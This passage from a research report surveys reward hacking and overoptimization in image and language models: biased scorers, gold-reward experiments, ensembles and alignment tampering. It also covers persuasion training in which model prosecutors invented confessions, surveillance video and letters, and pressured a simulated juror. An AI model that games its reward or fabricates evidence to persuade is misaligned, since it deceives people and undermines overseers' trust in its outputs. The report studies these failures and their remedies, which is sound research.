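The aesthetic predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the images with the highest ratings were mostly artwork. The formula in the previous section would therefore predict a drift towards artwork. The cartoon style is harder to explain, because nothing in the reward specified it. Black and colleagues guess that Stable Diffusion's training data may have shown animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that the describing model may recognise simple drawings more easily.

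The counting case is the clearest example of reward hacking. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described the pictures. One picture showed eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas". The writing influenced LLaVA's output about the number of turtles, so the proxy reward rose while the count stayed wrong. Black and colleagues give this example in an appendix and don't report how often it happened.

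The sample pictures in the main part of the paper come from the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate. These versions were chosen by hand, so the pictures show the results of carefully stopped runs.

The learned style spread beyond the training prompts. A model trained for aesthetic quality on 45 animals also scored higher on 38 other animals and, to a lesser degree, on 50 everyday objects. After training, the model produced the style without the scorer, so the style meets the first two tests of a disposition. The experiment did not test whether later training would remove the style.

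Frozen scorers can also reduce variety. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports that a model collapsed to producing one kind of high-reward image, and attributes this to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes collapse to maximising average reward itself, as Korbak and colleagues did for language models. Both image papers call the collapse "reward hacking", using the term more broadly than this report does.

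### Which traits image scorers exaggerate

Later work has found much the same symptoms in newer models, most commonly oversaturated colour. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes late-stage training in which rewards keep rising while colours oversaturate, artefacts appear and styles become monotonous. *NormGuard* (2026) also reports over-sharpening and unnatural lighting. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a model late in training inserted people who were not in the prompt and drifted towards an animated style. A KL penalty was among the measures that delayed these effects.

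Vivid colour and unrequested people resemble attention-seeking output as defined earlier, since they can win approval without adding anything the user asked for. But whether a model develops this trait depends on the scorer used in training. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image model Janus-Pro against different scorers. When trained against HPS, which imitates people's preferences between images, the model produced striking, oversaturated scenes that matched the prompt less well. Training against an object detector led to plainer scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

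Whichever scorer was used, the pictures often had structural defects such as duplicated limbs and distorted tennis rackets. Hong and colleagues tested whether scorers penalise such defects, using 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one defective image. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Hong and colleagues regard the defects as reward hacking, but the pair test fits at least as well with a weaker interpretation, that these two scorers, like StyleGAN's discriminator, just did not penalise the defects.

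They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate the trained models' pictures on a separate benchmark:

| Janus-Pro model | Training reward | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1 billion parameters | HPS | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 7 billion parameters | HPS and object detector | 0.57 | 0.68 |
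| 7 billion parameters | HPS and a scorer for defects | 0.66 | 0.58 |

HPS made the larger model's pictures more attractive but less realistic, while it improved the smaller model's pictures on both measures. A weak generator probably has many obvious faults that even a biased scorer can help correct. Combining HPS with the detector prevented the loss of realism in these ratings, although Hong and colleagues still saw saturated colours in the pictures. Adding the defect scorer raised realism the most but somewhat reduced aesthetic quality.

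### How much depends on the strength of training

A frozen critic need not cause exaggeration. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, trained a discriminator to separate real images from a model's own, froze it, and used its log-odds as the reward, with a KL penalty. A perfect discriminator of this kind gives the reward log(p_data / p_ref), where p_ref describes the model before this training. Putting that reward into the formula for the best generator with β = 1 gives

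p_ref · exp(log(p_data / p_ref)) = p_data

The best generator therefore reproduces the data exactly. In the earlier example, sunsets would fall from 30% of the generator's pictures to the correct 10%. At β = 0.5, the same frozen critic would reduce them to 2.8%.

In practice, the generated images matched real ones best with β between 0.1 and 0.2, perhaps because real training stops short of the optimum. At 0.05 the model covered less of the variety in the data, and at 0.025 it collapsed. The critic was frozen throughout, so these differences came from the strength of training alone.

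Beltran-Velez and colleagues also trained models against ImageReward, a scorer based on human preferences. Stronger training made the pictures brighter and whiter. This drift was smaller when they started from a model that the discriminator-based reward had already improved. They attribute this to the model having fewer ordinary faults left for the preference training to correct.

Longer training has a similar effect. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that very long training reduced diversity and made colours increasingly saturated. PickScore, another preference scorer, eventually gave the oversaturated pictures lower scores, so it does not reward saturation without limit. By contrast, the method in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimises only the noise from which a picture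 starts. When trained for aesthetic quality, it retained more than 99% of the original diversity, but the aesthetic score rose by only 0.06, to 6.18.

Training against a frozen scorer can also bring real improvement. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) studied a version of Stable Diffusion trained against a detector that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time. With eight pictures from the original model, people found a correct one for only 52% of those prompts. On other prompts, looking through three pictures from the original model worked about as well as taking one from the trained model.

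The measured improvement depended on the judge. Bhatnagar compared one picture from the trained model with the best of 16 from the original, chosen by a vision-language model. In the first of two checks, people put the trained model 5.5 percentage points ahead. On the same pictures, a detector similar to the one used in training showed a lead almost twice as large, and a vision-language judge showed none. An evaluation that uses a model similar to the training critic can therefore overstate the improvement.

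### Updating the scorer during training

If a frozen scorer's errors cause exaggeration, updating the scorer should help. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 3. When the scorer, PickScore, was frozen, human raters found the trained model's pictures more attractive than the original model's but lower in image quality. In the alternative method, whenever generated pictures began to score higher on average than a set of reference pictures, the image model's training paused while the scorer learned to rate the references higher, much as a GAN's discriminator does.

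Raters preferred the images produced with the updated scorer to those produced with the frozen one, on both image quality and aesthetics. This is the most direct comparison of the two designs in image models. However, the reference pictures came from another image generator, Qwen-Image, so the updated scorer had information that the frozen one lacked, and part of the benefit may come from imitating those pictures. Mao and colleagues also found that some of PickScore's bias remained.

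### What carries over to language models

Reinforcement learning on an already trained image model resembles RLHF more closely than GAN training does. Both start from a model that can already produce varied output, and both usually train it against a frozen scorer. A GAN's generator starts untrained, so its mode collapse is mostly a failure to acquire variety, whereas a language model can lose variety it had before reinforcement learning began.

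That loss does occur in text. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes language models that settle on a narrow range of high-scoring answers while every standard measurement looks normal. As with pictures of the same dog, no one can see the problem by checking one output at a time.

The mechanism behind exaggeration should also carry over to text, because the formula for a frozen critic applies to any kind of output. The exaggerated traits will differ, since oversaturated colour has no exact counterpart in prose. Image experiments cannot show whether text scorers overrate length, flattery or confidence. The turtle pictures may have a closer parallel, because a text generator can exploit the reading errors of a language model that judges answers without first learning to draw letters.

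Cycling matters less for most language models, since it requires a critic that keeps changing. It could return when developers train a text critic alongside the generator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a discriminator updated too rarely gives a noisy reward that is open to hacking. Its remedies include updating the discriminator several times for each generator update and keeping a store of older examples. The slope penalties that stabilise GANs are harder to apply to text, which consists of separate tokens and cannot vary smoothly as image pixels can.

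Image experiments offer very little evidence about persuasion. They measure whether a picture scores well or pleases raters, and none of those described here measured whether anyone's beliefs changed. The turtle pictures come closest, since the writing in them affected LLaVA's output, but Black and colleagues did not test whether it would mislead people.

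## Experiments with a known gold reward

To observe overoptimization, researchers have to measure the gold reward as well as the proxy reward. This is expensive when human judgment is the standard, because people have to rate new answers at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose score is the gold reward by definition, so they could score any answer at almost no cost.

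The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues used these choices to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the generator against one frozen proxy at a time, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy reward and the gold reward.

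One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten drafts, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy reward rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Scores for a single prompt vary a lot, so the main results are averages over many prompts.

### The overoptimization curves

The averages showed clear overoptimization, and Gao and colleagues found a short formula for each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, the gain in gold reward is

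best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α describes how quickly the gold reward improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 drafts, with a gain of 1.25. A better proxy with a β of 0.1 would double the possible gain, but the peak would lie at 25 nats, far more than anyone could reach by selecting among drafts. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve can't hold very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

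Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to produce the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

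Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Under reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy size, and the benefit of a larger proxy came from a smaller β. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

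A generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than the smaller generator and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly identical. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also warned that the curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

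The reinforcement learning formula also gives a prediction about retraining the critic. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β · log(d/k)) = d · (α − β · log d) + β · d · log k

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows slowly with the number of stages and offsets only the losses described by β. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it.

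### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. The theory of Aouad and colleagues, described earlier, predicts that with enough optimisation, the best achievable gold reward grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the September 2026 version of their paper, they tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the peak gold reward when each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers.

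For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) fit clearly better only for the larger proxies. Under either rule, returns diminish quickly. On the √(log M) curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly more than going from 6,000 to 60,000, though the second step takes ten times as many new comparisons.

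The pattern held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. However, they enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest version covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts. The researchers also chose among or reweighted answers from a fixed generator, and left actual training for future work.

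### What ensembles fixed

If different proxies make different mistakes, combining several should cancel some of the errors. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters, and trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. They then combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies.

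In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 drafts, using the ensemble's lowest score and penalizing disagreement each eliminated overoptimization. Averaging the scores did not eliminate it when labels were noisy, because one large overestimate can still raise the average. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% compared with a single proxy. In reinforcement learning, the same two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

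The results were less encouraging with real human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. Yet when two separately pretrained models ranked the same 16 answers, they put different ones first more than half the time. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members shared their pretraining, and both beat a single model.

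No ensemble could remove the errors that all its members shared. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically by proving that a growing ensemble converges on whatever its members prefer on average, including any bias they share. Ensembles are therefore good at reducing random error but do little to correct biases that every critic learned from the same data.

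### Which features text critics overrate

Finding those shared preferences requires a controlled comparison, because a longer answer may also be better. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They showed 100 pairs of answers per feature to reward models, to language models acting as judges, and to people.

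Reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1%. People also liked the lists, and the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of those pairs. The clearest errors concerned jargon and vagueness (for example, saying that exercise "supports health" without explaining how), where the choices differed more than half the time. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

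Language-model judges chose the flattering version of an answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people, but reward models chose it no more often than people did. This suggests that RLAIF with a general-purpose judge would push a generator towards flattery more strongly than RLHF with one of these reward models. However, the questions were single-turn and in English, and the researchers generated the opinions that the flattering answers agreed with.

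The training data explain part of the pattern. When only one of two answers contained a list, human raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn a strong preference from mild tendencies like these. Its average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% with extra training on examples in which the exaggerated answer loses. This training helped most with vagueness and jargon, while disagreement over flattery rose slightly.

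Newer reward models have different faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five of them, including the top model in a standard ranking. On school maths problems, an older model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

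All five models favoured a confident tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the models' accuracy at preferring them to wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one without the hedge. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced the length and confidence biases but did little to reduce sycophancy. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark that also covers appeals to authority, attractive presentation and emotional tone.

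### From a biased critic to a biased generator

A generator does not necessarily acquire a bias measured in its critic. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the reward models that had favoured confidence. After 600 steps, the model's expressed confidence had not changed. When they added a penalty for length, answers became shorter as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

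Lamparth and colleagues conclude that blocking one route to a high score diverted training to another. Some of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since short answers leave less room for hedging or working through a problem. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend checking several features at once in the optimised generator's answers.

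Optimising against a judge can also raise the score without making the answers noticeably better or worse. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to write instructions that a second, frozen model read before answering. The reward was the score from 1 to 10 that a judge, Command R+, gave the answer.

| Measure | Without trained instructions | With trained instructions |
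|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| Average human rating | 6.22 | 6.24 |
| Correct mathematics and reasoning answers | 45.9% | 44.2% |

The first two rows concern one answering model, and the third averages over three. The answers also scored higher with three judges not used in training, so the judges seem to reward some of the same features. Length is an unlikely explanation, because asking the model for longer answers lowered its score with all three judges. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that layout explains the higher scores, since the new answers usually set out their reasoning in separate paragraphs with explanatory headings, but they did not test layout on its own. Annotators who knew that answers might be manipulated flagged 14% of the new answers, only slightly more than the 12% of ordinary answers they flagged.

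### Alignment tampering

Bias can come from the generator as well as from the critic or its data, because in RLHF the generator usually writes the answers that people compare. Suppose a model's best answers about cars tend to mention one brand. Raters choose those answers because they are helpful, but their choices don't record the reason, so a reward model may learn that mentioning the brand is good. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) gave this effect its name. The effect doesn't require intent, although the name suggests it.

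One experiment used a generator whose better answers tended to include the word "AI", especially when the prompt contained the phrase "can you". GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the top and bottom answers formed a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the top answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the bottom answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs.

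Training then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. Choosing the best of 16 drafts instead raised it to 60%. The same selection method amplified nine other biases that the researchers had built into generators, including sexism, promotion of Nike and talk of self-preservation.

Two further experiments separate the generator's role from the critic's. In one, Hahm and colleagues replaced the biased reward model with four outside models that preferred answers without "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. Best-of-n selection still amplified the word, because this generator's good answers so often contained it. Testing a critic on matched pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would not reveal this problem. In the other, Hahm and colleagues trained two ordinary generators against reward models built from the biased comparisons. The share of answers containing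 the word rose too, but only from 10% to 21% for one generator and from 11% to 15% for the other.

A weak link between bias and quality can be enough for the bias to grow. When answers with the word were only slightly better, selection from 16 drafts still raised the word's share from 11% to 33%. When there was no difference in quality, the share did not grow. In another test, favouring the word in 5% of the comparisons was enough to raise its share.

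Retraining the reward model on new answers slowed the word's spread markedly only in the fifth round. In the second and third rounds, it spread almost as fast as in the first. By the fifth, nearly all the new answers contained the word, so the comparisons no longer rewarded it. The improvement in answer quality slowed as well. Two reward models designed to resist hacking kept the word to about 60–70% of answers, but the generators trained with them beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third design, the word reached 100% of answers, and the generator won more than 90% of comparisons.

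Hahm and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this happens in ordinary training, since they created the link between bias and quality on purpose. Milder links seem likely to me in any model that learned from human writing. For example, if a generator writes its most careful answers as lists, raters who don't care about lists could still teach it to write more of them.

### A gold model is not a person

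A gold model makes overoptimization measurable, but it has its own biases and errors. In the riddle experiment, the draft with the highest proxy score out of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored it at 0.55, slightly above "A sponge". Most people would rank the two the other way, but the change still counts as an improvement in the experiment.

The curves therefore don't show errors that the proxy shares with the gold model. If both overrate lists, a generator that fills its answers with lists will appear to improve. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Where the two models share a bias, people's satisfaction could peak earlier than the measured gold reward, or at a lower level, so the general shape of the curves is more trustworthy than any particular stopping point.

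Some later researchers checked their results with people. Alazraki and colleagues collected human ratings. In a survey by Hahm and colleagues, the winner alone contained "AI" in 36% of pairs and the loser alone in 1.3%, nearly the same imbalance that GPT-4.1 had produced. None of these experiments measured persuasion.

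## Experiments that reward a model for moving a simulated audience

Researchers can study persuasion directly by making the critic an audience and rewarding the generator for changing what that audience believes or chooses. Two studies did this with language models as the audience. In one, the generator came to invent evidence almost every time. In the other, false claims usually became more common but stayed rare, and in some runs they declined.

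### A prosecutor and a model juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had already turned the court's trial reports, which date from 1674 to 1913, into persuasion games by splitting each trial into separate items of evidence. This fixed list makes fabrication easier to identify, because any witness, document, object, date or figure a prosecutor cites is invented if it appears in neither the list nor the description of the charge.

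Each game has three rounds. The prosecutor sees the evidence and presents an argument. The juror, a frozen language model that doesn't see the list, replies with its probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is its probability after the third round, and f is a score for using the required format. Moving the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore earns 0.8, whether the argument was true or false. The prompt asked prosecutors to be honest, but honesty had no effect on the reward.

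Wei and colleagues used GRPO to train two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases for 100 steps with a light KL penalty, and tested them on 100 other cases. They made one juror stubborn by starting it at a 0.1 probability of guilt and instructing it to demand overwhelming proof. Training raised this juror's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, out of a possible 0.9. This left the juror 96% certain of guilt on average. Fabricated claims also rose during training, from about one per game to more than six.

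One case, tried before 1914, concerned a sailor's stolen clothes. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that the prosecutor had offered no confession and no eyewitness to the theft. In the second round, the trained 4B model produced a handwritten note ("I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell.") and surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed at the time.

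Prosecutors fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, which started at 0.5, compared with nearly 100% after training against the stubborn juror. A plausible reason is that the real evidence often fell short of what the stubborn juror required. Prosecutors could also earn more reward by moving the stubborn juror, because a juror that starts at 0.5 can shift by at most 0.5.

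The habit of fabricating carried over to two tasks from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). In one, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more on these tasks after their courtroom training, and the larger model's fabrications more than doubled. This is fairly close transfer, because the model still has to persuade someone in both tasks.

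### Which strategies paid off

Fabrication was one of 42 persuasion strategies that Wei and colleagues tracked, using a language model to check each transcript. They classed 31 strategies as aligned and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned ones are either distortive, meaning that they misstate facts, or coercive, meaning that they put pressure on the listener. The trained prosecutors' transcripts include these:

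| Strategy | Group | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Distortive | Presenting evidence that isn't on the list | The confession note and the surveillance video |
| Misrepresentation | Distortive | Distorting an item that is on the list | Claiming that only one defendant could enter a room, when its key was on the outside of the door |
| Procedural manipulation | Coercive | Misstating the rules to make conviction easier | Claiming that a single letter shifts the burden of proof |
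| Belief coercion | Coercive | Dictating the juror's probability or verdict | Announcing that the probability of guilt is now 98% or higher |

The other distortive strategies are false promises and rumours, and the other coercive ones are threats, social punishment, discouragement, impersonating an authority and making someone dependent. After training, prosecutors used over 25% more kinds of misaligned strategy per game. The line between aligned and misaligned strategies is debatable. Wei and colleagues count time pressure, a sense of scarcity and appeals to guilt or fear as aligned, though many people would call them manipulative.

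Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 transcripts to find out which strategies went with larger shifts in belief. Some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce better arguments, so they subtracted the average effects of the case, the prompt and the model from both the juror's final probability and the record of whether a strategy appeared. They then correlated what remained.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies with the strongest positive correlations. But logical appeal and anchoring (setting a first reference point for the listener) also worked. The reward did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones, so training could favour whichever effective strategy the model found most easily.

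These are still correlations. The prosecutor sees the juror's latest probability before each new argument, so the juror's probability can influence the arguments as well as be influenced by them. A prosecutor may announce that guilt is 90% likely because the juror is already nearly convinced, or invent a confession because the juror remains unconvinced.

### Deception or failure to recognise a fabrication

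Wei and colleagues call a model's false claim deception if the model can identify it as unsupported, and hallucination if it can't. To separate the two, they collected fabricated claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked each version of the model whether each claim was true, in two ways. In the direct test, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they replayed the conversation to just before the fabrication, where a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer.

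Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the model were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. All versions made more mistakes in the courtroom role than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications occur because the model fails to recognise them as false. The direct questions provide clearer evidence for this than the courtroom ones, since a model trained to win over a judge might also give that judge a false answer.

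In a further experiment, Wei and colleagues added training on labelled true and false claims, which made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications. The number of misaligned strategies per game barely changed, which suggests that failure to spot fabrications was not the main problem.

### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy was a prompt that defined all 42 strategies and forbade the misaligned ones. Wei and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the models on 614 clean demonstrations, which are transcripts without any misaligned strategy, before reinforcement learning began. These came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model. A third remedy changed the reward:

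reward = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f − 0.3 · (number of different misaligned strategies used)

| Remedy | Stage | Fall in misaligned strategies, 4B | Fall in misaligned strategies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Prompt and the model's own demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
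| Prompt and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Prompt, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

Without the penalty, the prompt and the demonstrations helped less as reinforcement learning continued, and the models soon returned to misaligned strategies. Models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer of these strategies than the others at the same stage. In one transcript, a model listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and wrote that it would avoid them, but then cited an invented letter dated 1 November 1849 in its argument.

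The penalty's effect lasted better because it changed what training rewarded, but it made the prosecutors less persuasive. The shift they produced in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0%, or by 31.0% and 48.5% with GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations. Training without a penalty had increased that shift by about 76% and 132%, although with a plainer prompt. Honest arguments could still be persuasive: in the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor trained with all three remedies relied on the real evidence and had moved the juror's belief to 0.82 by the second round.

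Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive strategies. Distortion was harder to remove, possibly because the penalty counts each strategy only once per game. The first fabrication incurs a penalty of 0.3, and further fabrications in the same game add nothing to it. If a false confession raises the juror's probability from 0.45 to 0.9, the reward gained still exceeds the penalty.

The same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as the juror, measured the use of strategies and supplied the penalty, so prosecutors could have learned to exploit its errors. Doctoral students reviewed 30 transcripts and agreed with 95% of the model's verdicts. These transcripts came from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, so the check supports the measured benefit of the penalty. None came from models trained on belief shift alone, so the exact fabrication counts for those models are less certain.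 The remedies also helped with a different juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and on the house and nutrition tasks.

### Customers, voters and social media users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a gentler form of training. Their models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each source text, a model wrote two versions, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 different people choosing between them, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

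They tested the trained models on 1,024 new source texts per task, using GPT-4o to check for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Behaviour | Model | Before | After | Relative change | Audience gain (points above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% | 0.52 |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% | 5.93 |
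| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% | 3.04 |
| Populist language in elections | Llama | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% | 4.87 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% | 3.04 |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% | 4.87 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% | 7.51 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% | 2.43 |
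| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% | 7.51 |
| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% | 2.43 |

The last column shows how far above 50% the trained model's share of audience choices was when it competed with its untrained version. El and Zou call the pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that a model competes more successfully but becomes less aligned. Their abstract pairs some gains with harms from different runs. For elections, it reports Llama's 4.9-point gain alongside increases in disinformation and populism that come from Qwen.

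The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The definition of disinformation is also narrow, since the check flags only numbers that are not in the source article. For example, it flagged a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. The check would miss a false claim without a number and would flag a correct figure from another source.

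Qwen's increase is also too large for the audience's choices alone to explain easily. Choosing between two drafts can at most double the frequency of any feature, since the chance that at least one draft contains it is at most twice the chance for a single draft. Disinformation rose 2.9-fold with text feedback and 2.4-fold without it. The counts are small enough that chance could have contributed, and fine-tuning itself may have made the model less careful. El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen drafts, which would have helped separate these explanations.

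The gains in audience choices did not depend much on falsehood. Llama's sales pitches gained 5.93 points, while misrepresentation rose by only 0.32 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those extra pitches would account for about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose with almost no gain in audience choices.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The original audience had short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The new audience also chose the trained models more often, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Across both audiences, both models and both training methods, disinformation on social media rose in three runs and fell in five. Misrepresentation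 and populist language rose in all eight, though misrepresentation stayed below 4%.

The check for populism looks for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", so the consistent rise in detected populism is some evidence that this loop favours emphatic, attention-seeking language, at least in campaign statements.

### What a simulated audience can show

El and Zou also tested whether their sales results held for people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one by Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices, because the choices covered only 49 pairs of descriptions and each participant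 made about 24 choices.

This check shows that a preference learned from a simulated audience can carry over to people, but it provides little evidence about falsehood. At Llama's rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would have contained a misrepresentation. Participants stated which description they preferred, but El and Zou did not measure whether anyone came to believe something untrue.

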